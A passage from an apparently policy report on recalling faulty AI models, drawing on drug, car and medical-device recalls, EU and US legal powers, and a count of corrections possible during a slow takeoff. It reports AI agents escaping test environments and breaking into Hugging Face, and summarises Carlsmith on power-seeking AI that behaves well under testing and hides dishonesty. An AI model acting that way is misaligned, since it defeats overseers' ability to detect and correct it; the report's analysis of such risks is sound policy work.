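Recalls of children's products did better, but still poorly. *New KID reports show urgent improvements needed in the children's product recall* (2024), from the campaign group Kids In Danger, reported that recalls succeeded for 22% of the products in consumers' hands. According to the WHIO news site, this figure covers recalls from 2022 and includes items that people had destroyed.

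### Rofecoxib and the delay before a recall

Completion rates start counting only once someone announces a recall. For some drugs, most of the harm happens before then.

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in the United States in 1999. In November 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved a new label describing the results in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale.

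Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after VIGOR was published. By then it had results from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Unlike VIGOR, APPROVe had a placebo group. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people taking rofecoxib and 26 taking the placebo, in groups of about 1,300 each. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) pooled the available trials and argued that the danger was clear by the end of 2000.

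Withdrawing the drug was fairly simple because doctors could move patients to other painkillers straight away. Recognising the fault was much harder, because heart attacks are common and a doctor who sees one can't tell whether a pill caused it. A chatbot that made users slightly more likely to stop taking their medicines would be difficult to catch for the same reason. Its developer could learn more by comparing users of two versions, but only if it tracked their health, which chatbot developers don't normally do.

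### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Carmakers now carry out some recalls by updating the car's software over the internet. These recalls are the closest match to correcting a hosted model, because the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer and the maker doesn't have to produce any parts.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers were using it. In its filing, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". However, Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings. The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers' attention on the road.

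NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025. About 14,000 of these were remedied only during 2025, more than a year after the recall began.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles had fixed the faults in Autopilot. Cars that already had the recall update had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA had also tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings to the driver began. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.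 Tesla had since released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall, according to the agency's summary, quoted in Auto Dealer Today.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics for *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

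The 20 crashes don't show that the update failed. Nobody published how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, so their crash rate can't be compared with the earlier one. The camera test is stronger evidence, but it covered only one part of the remedy under one condition.

Even when nearly every car has been updated, much of the danger may remain. If the update prevented half of the misuse in cars that received it, 50.6% of the misuse would remain with 98.8% of cars updated, and 50% would remain with all of them updated. A more effective update would reduce misuse far more than reaching the remaining cars. So would keeping the existing update switched on, since an owner who never opts in counts as remedied but gets only part of the protection.

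### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis are an even closer match for a hosted model, since Waymo operates the cars itself and no owner can turn a correction off. In September 2025, one of its taxis in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on.

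Cameras on the Austin, Texas, school district's buses were recording the same behaviour. In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. The district later told NHTSA about 19 incidents, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one, a taxi passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Government Technology reproduces her letter).

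Waymo installed another update on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the company's view that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Waymo filed the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after the update. When a company can update its whole fleet remotely, the legal recall may therefore come after the repair.

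The Austin school district's spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. The district had counted 23 incidents in all by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route.

Some of the five incidents after Waymo's letter may have happened before the November update, so they are weak evidence that the update failed. The January incidents are much stronger evidence and show that the fault survived in some form. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the update made the fault rarer without knowing how often Waymo's taxis encountered school buses.

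The Austin school district had asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and keep its taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient. O'Brien and colleagues want model developers to be prepared to take this kind of precaution, restricting the riskiest use until they know whether a patch works. Waymo could have restored full service once the district's cameras stopped recording violations.

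The district could also check Waymo's claims with its cameras. Most customers of a hosted model have no comparable check unless they keep their own tests and rerun them after each correction.

### Medical devices that contain AI

Medical device recalls provide some evidence about how soon faults in AI products are found. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

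Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning tests of how well the device works with patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is similar to one already on sale but often requires no clinical trial. If some devices get their first realistic test in hospitals, early recalls are to be expected.

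The study can't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because makers that test their devices may also differ from the others in ways that affect recalls. Publicly traded companies also had a disproportionate share of recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their devices and report problems with them. The 6.3% figure probably understates how many of the devices will eventually be recalled, since many were new. Still, the timing of the recalls suggests that AI developers should expect to correct a model most often soon after release, when they know least about how people will use it.

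### How far the comparison applies to models

The table compares these products with the main ways of supplying a model. An embedded model is one that comes installed on a phone or computer or in a browser.

| Product | Can the maker trace it? | Remote repair | Copying | Substitutes | Legal duty in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Mostly, but less well with age | Software faults only | No | Loan car, if offered | Notify owners and repair free |
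| Household goods | Seldom, unless buyers register | Rarely | No | Usually a similar product | Report serious hazards; most recalls are voluntary |
| Prescription drug | To the pharmacy, then through patients' records | No | No | Often another drug | Most withdrawals are voluntary, but the FDA can end approval |
| AI medical device | Usually, through hospitals | Often, for software | Rarely | Another device, or staff without it | Report serious corrections; the FDA can order a recall |
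| Hosted model | Yes | Yes, for every user | Users get only its output | Another model, after testing | No general recall duty |
| Embedded model | Through the system's maker | Yes, once the device updates | Sometimes possible | A hosted model | No general recall duty |
| Open-weight model | No | No | Unlimited | Newer models, for those who want them | No general recall duty |

An embedded model is most like a car that receives updates over the internet. Downloaded weights look more like goods in people's homes, since their makers have lost track of them.

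The comparison with AI models is limited, because even the worst product recall gets easier with time as cars rust, toasters break and tablets expire. There are fewer Takata airbags on the road every year, partly because cars whose owners ignored every recall letter are eventually scrapped. A downloaded copy of a model's weights, however, works as well after ten years as it did on the first day.

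Products also can't copy themselves, and their owners can't copy them almost for free. Tesla knew that its recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and that number stayed the same for two years. The number of copies of an open-weight model can grow after the developer announces the fault, as happened when Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2. Nobody can calculate a recall's completion rate without knowing how many copies exist.

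Car owners and people who hold a withdrawn AI model can also have different motives. A faulty airbag is most likely to kill the driver, so a clear warning gives the driver a reason to act, whereas some people keep a withdrawn model because they want the behavior that got it withdrawn.

A regulator would learn almost nothing from applying the completion rate used for car recalls to a hosted model. A correction needs no spare parts or current addresses and reaches every user at once, so the developer would score close to 100% even if the correction didn't work. The regulator would do better to repeat the test that exposed the fault, as NHTSA did when it covered the camera in a Tesla.

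## Who can legally order a model withdrawn

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled. US federal law has no equivalent, so American officials have relied on laws written for other purposes.

### The EU's definitions and powers

The AI Act treats models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, can do many kinds of task. A system is a product built with a model, such as the pharmacy's help desk. Article 3 defines the recall of a system as any measure meant to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have it. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

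Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense and get back hardly any copies. The definition of a recall also mentions only deployers, a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore doesn't clearly cover a copy that someone runs at home as a hobby.

The Act does not define the recall of a model, but it allows one. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. For a recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

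The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

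Providers of high-risk systems will also have to act without an order. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to tell distributors and deployers. The *Article 20* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting dates. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

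| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 20, for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 20, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

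The Omnibus leaves a large gap for older systems. If a company sells a hiring tool before December 2027, Article 20 won't apply to the tool unless the company later changes its design significantly. The company therefore has a reason to leave the tool as it is. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The ban on sexual images covers the kind of fault reporters found in Grok. When people get around a provider's safeguards, the provider must take adequate corrective measures. These need only be reasonable for the way it released the system, and the Omnibus gives open-source releases as an example. A company that hosts its image generator will probably have to do more than one that published the weights and can no longer change them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans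 non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### How far the Commission has gone

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not publicly announced any recall or withdrawal of a general-purpose model. It had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission says it prefers informal technical discussions and uses its formal powers when these aren't enough.

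The Commission spoke more firmly after AI agents escaped from test environments. In the best-known incident, over 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

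The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if a court accepts the official's view, a recall would be an odd remedy for a model the company has never supplied to anyone. The Commission would need the company to stop running the model internally, and Article 93 does not list that measure.

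### What an EU order could reach

An order would work best against a hosted model. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that the Act covers providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market. A US developer could obey by refusing requests from EU customers, using billing addresses and the locations of internet connections to identify them. This is easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. Some users would disguise their location, and customers elsewhere could keep using the model unless the developer withdrew it worldwide.

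The same order would cut off an EU company's product if the product relies on the developer's servers. If the company runs its own copy of the weights, an order to the developer would not affect the product, and a national authority would have to act against the product. The AI Office can do this itself only for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines.

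An order could do very little about weights that people have already downloaded outside the EU. The developer could delete its download page, but the Act gives the Commission no authority over a person running a copy in Brazil. The Act would apply to that person if they offered a service to EU customers, but a fine would be hard to collect from someone with no money or property in Europe.

### Liability for missing updates

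The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. This gives them a financial reason to correct faults before anyone orders them to, but the directive gives no one the power to order a withdrawal. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Under the previous rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by proving that a product had no defect when it went on sale. The new directive removes this defence when the manufacturer controls the product's updates and the defect comes from a software update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A developer that knows its medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and doesn't correct it could therefore owe compensation to a patient injured by following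 the advice.

This liability depends on the manufacturer's control over the product, much as corrections do. A manufacturer that supplies a safety update isn't responsible if the owner fails to install it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model is probably exempt, but a company that puts the same model into a product it sells is not.

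The directive works through national laws, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, and the courts there must instead interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The rules will also vary a little between countries. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove this defence for some products. That choice could decide many AI cases, because developers often can't explain why a model fails.

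### Powers that US officials have borrowed

The Fable 5 suspension was the first known case of the US government using export controls against a particular leading AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might also need to control access, because an internal tool that forwards a foreign colleague's request to the model could break the same rules.

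Export controls are an unreliable way to recall a model because they restrict who may use it, regardless of its faults. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship could have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans without correcting the fault. Export rules also generally exclude software that its developer has already published, so they are of little use for recalling open-weight models.

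The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021, it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' images. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

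In 2023, the FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models developed from them, and to tell other companies that held the images or models to delete them too. It also banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Without the ban, Rite Aid could have replaced the deleted models with others that had the same fault.

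These orders show that the FTC can have a model destroyed, but it must first establish that the company acted unfairly or deceptively, or get the company to settle. A model could be dangerous even if its developer collected the data lawfully and described the product honestly. The companies also still held the models they agreed to delete, and the FTC would have had no comparable way to retrieve weights from thousands of anonymous users.

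State laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law gives state officials a general power to recall a model. Texas has banned some deliberate misuses of AI, and its attorney general can ask a court to stop them, but companies first get 60 days to correct the violation.

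### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required some developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models promptly. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

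The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or derivative "controlled by a developer". Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the duty after open-source developers objected that they couldn't switch off models on other people's computers. Developers could comply with the narrower duty, but it left out the copies that are hardest to correct. In the invented example near the start of this report, shutting down everything the developer could change would still leave 13% of the faulty use, most of it on downloaded weights.

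Newsom objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. His veto therefore doesn't show that a shutdown duty was unworkable. For hosted models, the duty would have required little beyond what careful developers already needed, and it might have led them to test their off-switches before an emergency.

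### Emergency orders or a legal process

The main argument for letting officials act at once is that suspending a safe model does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running. A mistaken suspension interrupts customers' service for some days, but a hostile group may use a dangerous model to break into a hospital's computers, and no later order can undo that. Officials may also have secret intelligence they can't show the developer, and the developer has a commercial reason to play down the danger.

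An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a jailbreak is as bad as officials fear and would do 100 units of harm a day, while suspending the model would do 3. The expected harm from the jailbreak is 5 units a day, so the suspension is worthwhile even though the alarm is probably false. But if two days of testing reduce the chance to 2%, the expected harm falls to 2 units a day and the suspension should end. An order can therefore stop being justified within days, and officials who don't have to justify it again may never check.

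Defenders of a statutory process also worry about how officials might use such a power. In June, the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Even if officials acted only for safety reasons, outsiders had no published standard or evidence they could use to confirm it. Companies that expect unpredictable orders may become less willing to report faults, including faults in one another's models. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control law from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

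A hearing can improve the order itself. In June, a hearing might have led officials to restrict only cybersecurity requests instead of banning all foreign users.

The EU has tried to make the process both fast and fair. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. Under that law, a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) requires the Commission to show a provider its evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply before fining it.

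The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act. This power could be especially valuable for open-weight models, because an order that arrives a day after release may be too late. A provider might challenge the power in court, since it appears in procedural rules and Article 93 doesn't mention it.

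The better case is for emergency orders that expire after a few days unless officials present evidence to an independent reviewer, who can hear secret material in private. The Commission's rules come close, but the provision on urgent measures sets no expiry date. A short deadline would also require people who can test a leading model within days. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

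## How many corrections a slow AI takeoff allows

Officials who order a withdrawal within days have only started the correction. Other people still have to carry it out, and during a slow takeoff AI would keep improving while they did. The case against relying on gradual progress for safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious mistakes come to light only after people have started using a model.
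2. Correcting a model takes time, and the correction reaches only some copies.
3. People come to depend on the model in the meantime, which makes it slower and more expensive to change.
4. Years of gradual progress may therefore leave room for only a few corrections that work.

### Where the argument comes from

David Collingridge described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is entrenched and hard to change. Slower development doesn't automatically solve this, because it gives people longer to notice a problem but also longer to build their work around the technology.

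In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a slow one, in which progress accelerates across the wider economy. He expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world radically before anyone built a very powerful one. If he is right, people will have a lot of experience with AI's faults by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, but they will also depend on AI far more than they would after a sudden breakthrough. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the upheaval that AI would cause before it became superhuman and concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole more likely to end well, though not unambiguously safer.

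Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives reasons why some mistakes might surface late. A capable AI system that seeks power in ways nobody intended might behave well in tests and wait until it had a good enough chance of gaining power. As systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, Carlsmith expects them to do fewer things that get them caught and corrected. He adds that people may also get better at catching them. If people don't, visible failures could become rarer as the danger grows, and a year without any would be weak evidence that the systems were safe.

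Carlsmith also notes that decision-makers may deploy a system they have doubts about because they expect to contain or correct any misbehaviour. Overestimating how well recalls work could therefore lead to more dangerous releases. Other incentives favour caution, and he cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But he worries more about systems that behave well enough to be useful, because a system that obviously misbehaves is hard to sell.

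The Pentagon's removal of Claude supports the premise about dependence. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor said IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the department would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. This rule is sensible, but it means a withdrawn model stays in use longest where the work is most important.

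The department eventually moved to other companies' models, so it depended more on AI in general than on Claude. If all the leading models had shared a fault, its only alternative would have been spreadsheets.

### Counting the corrections

The following count is this report's own, and it gives only a rough idea of how many corrections fit into a takeoff:

**sequential corrections = time available ÷ (detection + decision + repair + adoption)**

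All the terms are in days. Corrections are sequential when people need the result of one before they can start the next, for example because they are still learning whether their repair method works.

Suppose the takeoff lasts two years, or 730 days. The US controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and about 40 cycles of that length fit into two years. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude, and only about 3 cycles of that length fit. Neither period includes detecting a fault, and the Pentagon wasn't correcting a fault at all. Adding an invented detection time changes the results a great deal:

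| Time to detect each fault | Corrections in two years if the other steps take 18 days | Corrections in two years if the other steps take 220 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 3 |
| 30 days | 15 | 2 |
| 180 days | 3 | 1 |
| 365 days | 1 | 1 |

In a two-year takeoff, a developer that needs six months to notice each fault completes only 3 corrections, even if it does everything else in 18 days. Halving the detection time would double that to 6, while halving the 18 days would add none. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within about two days because users complained loudly. Faults that look like ordinary bad luck take much longer to notice. Merck withdrew rofecoxib nearly four years after the VIGOR trial was published. At that pace, the takeoff would end before the developer made its first correction.

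Customers' growing dependence on a model also reduces the number of corrections, because each one takes longer. If the first correction takes 18 days and each one after it takes 10% longer than the last, 17 fit into two years instead of 40, and the last of them takes 83 days. The 10% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly corrections slow down as customers build more around a model.

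The time available is just as uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast of what many people would call a slow takeoff. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Three years would allow about 60 of the short cycles or almost 5 of the long ones, again assuming that detection takes no time.

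### One fault in three channels

The count treats every correction as complete, but some use of the faulty model continues after most corrections. The formula near the start of this report gives the amount. Suppose 70% of a model's use is on hosted servers, 20% is in copies embedded in phones and browsers, and 10% is in copies that people run from downloaded weights. These shares and the other figures are invented.

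| Channel | Share of use | Control | Uptake | Efficacy | Remaining, as % of all faulty use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.3 |
| Embedded | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Open-weight | 0.1 | 0 | n/a | n/a | 10.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | | 30.7 |

Uptake matters most at this stage. The total would fall to 19% if every hosted customer and device owner accepted the fix, and to 23% if the fix were perfect but uptake stayed the same. It would fall to 24.4% if the downloaded copies could be controlled in the same way as the embedded ones.

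Suppose the developer keeps correcting the same fault, and each fix removes 90% of the faulty behaviour that the previous one left in the copies that receive it. The second correction reduces the total from 30.7% to 23.8%, and the third reduces it to 23.1%. Later corrections barely change the total, because the same customers refuse each fix and the developer still can't reach the same downloaded copies. A developer with time for 40 corrections would do hardly better against this fault than one with time for 3, unless it also found a way to reach more users.

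Once a larger share of use moves to downloaded weights, the developer's lack of control over those copies becomes the main limit on correction. If open-weight models made up 30% of use and hosted models 50%, the first fix would leave 46.9% of the faulty use in place, almost two-thirds of it on downloaded copies.

### How substitutes weaken a recall

A developer could shut down the hosted model instead of patching it. With the first set of shares, that would reduce the remaining faulty use to 17.4% if nobody switched to another model with the same fault. But if a fifth of the hosted use moved to an open-weight model that shared the fault, the total would be 31.4%, slightly more than after the patch. This comparison favors the patch because it assumes that nobody leaves the patched model, though people who wanted the fault would have a reason to.

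The June directive against Fable 5 had this problem. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It also reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted the directive lifted. If the results are right, suspending Fable 5 couldn't keep the reported findings from attackers. The suspension might still have kept other abilities from them, because Kimi K2.7 may not match Fable 5 at other tasks.

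How much a recall achieves therefore depends partly on how long the hosted model stays ahead of open ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

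Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are mostly longer. The UK AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's newer estimates, including one for visual reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly.

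| Source | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

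The differences between the rows don't show a trend, because the sources used different tests and models. All the estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and those hosts may make the models perform worse. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standard setups rather than with the coding tools that developers trained them to use.

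A lag in average scores can also understate how far open models trail the strongest closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

If an open equivalent does arrive after four months, there is time for six 18-day cycles but not for one 220-day cycle. Even seven months would be slightly too short for the longer cycle. If an organisation removed a model because of a dangerous ability and took as long as the Pentagon, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability before the removal was finished.

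This applies to abilities that some people want to misuse, but much less to defects such as wrong advice about medicines. An open model with the same test scores may give better advice, and most users who switched to it would welcome the improvement.

### Running corrections in parallel

Developers can work on several corrections at once. Twenty teams, each with a 220-day cycle, could complete 60 corrections in two years. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten known faults, and their work suggests that a developer may not need twenty human teams. Parallel work suits well-understood faults that are largely unrelated, such as invented legal citations and a tendency to reveal private data.

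Having more teams work on fixes helps less when the same customers have to test every fix. A pharmacy that uses the model for its help desk, for example, must retest the help desk after each fix, whichever team made it. If the developer combines 20 fixes into one release, the pharmacy only has to test once, but it is harder to tell which fix caused a new problem.

Parallel work also can't speed up learning that has to wait for events. Suppose developers rely on one training method to make their models honest, and discover after a year that it only teaches models to hide dishonesty better. Every model they trained that way may need correcting at once, and the replacement method will also have to be used for a while before anyone knows whether it works. Carlsmith points out that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers never coordinate. A customer's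 fallback model may therefore have the same fault as the main one.

More developers also means more faults to correct. Carlsmith expects the number of organisations able to build powerful systems to grow, and some of them will be overconfident or willing to take larger risks. Sixty corrections would be too few if the industry produced a hundred faults in the same two years.

### Replacing old versions with new ones

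Providers replace hosted models so often that many faulty versions will disappear without a recall. If half of a version's remaining users leave every six months, about 6% are left after two years. This turnover works well for defects that users dislike and developers avoid repeating. It needs no recall order or emergency team, and customers can plan for it.

Replacing a model doesn't remove a fault that carries over to the next version, and it can even keep people from learning about the fault. Suppose a provider replaces its model every 180 days and a certain harm takes 200 days to become visible. By the time anyone sees the harm, the model that caused it is out of service and a newer one, perhaps with the same fault, has been running for 20 days. Investigators then need records of the old version to find out whether the new one shares the fault. During a fast takeoff, developers may replace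 models more often, but illnesses and frauds won't be discovered any sooner.

Replacing old models with new ones also does little to prevent the misuse of downloaded models, because people who want a model without safeguards can keep an old version and run it faster on newer hardware.

### Recalling only some copies

A partial recall may be enough if the harm is proportional to use. With the first set of figures above, a correction that leaves 30.7% of the faulty use in place prevents about 69% of the bad medical advice. Most patients are then safer, though the developer should still try to correct the remaining use.

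The benefit is less certain if a single user's success could cause a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a correction stops all but 307 of them, the chance falls to about 26%, which is a large improvement but still far from safe.

Even this assumes that the people who keep access are a random selection of users, but attackers have the most reason to look for an uncorrected copy. If all 1,000 find one, the chance remains 63%, even though the developer has corrected more than two-thirds of the model's use. A partial recall therefore works better against careless or occasional misuse than against determined attackers. It can stop them only if uncorrected copies are hard to find or run.

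### Adapting without a recall

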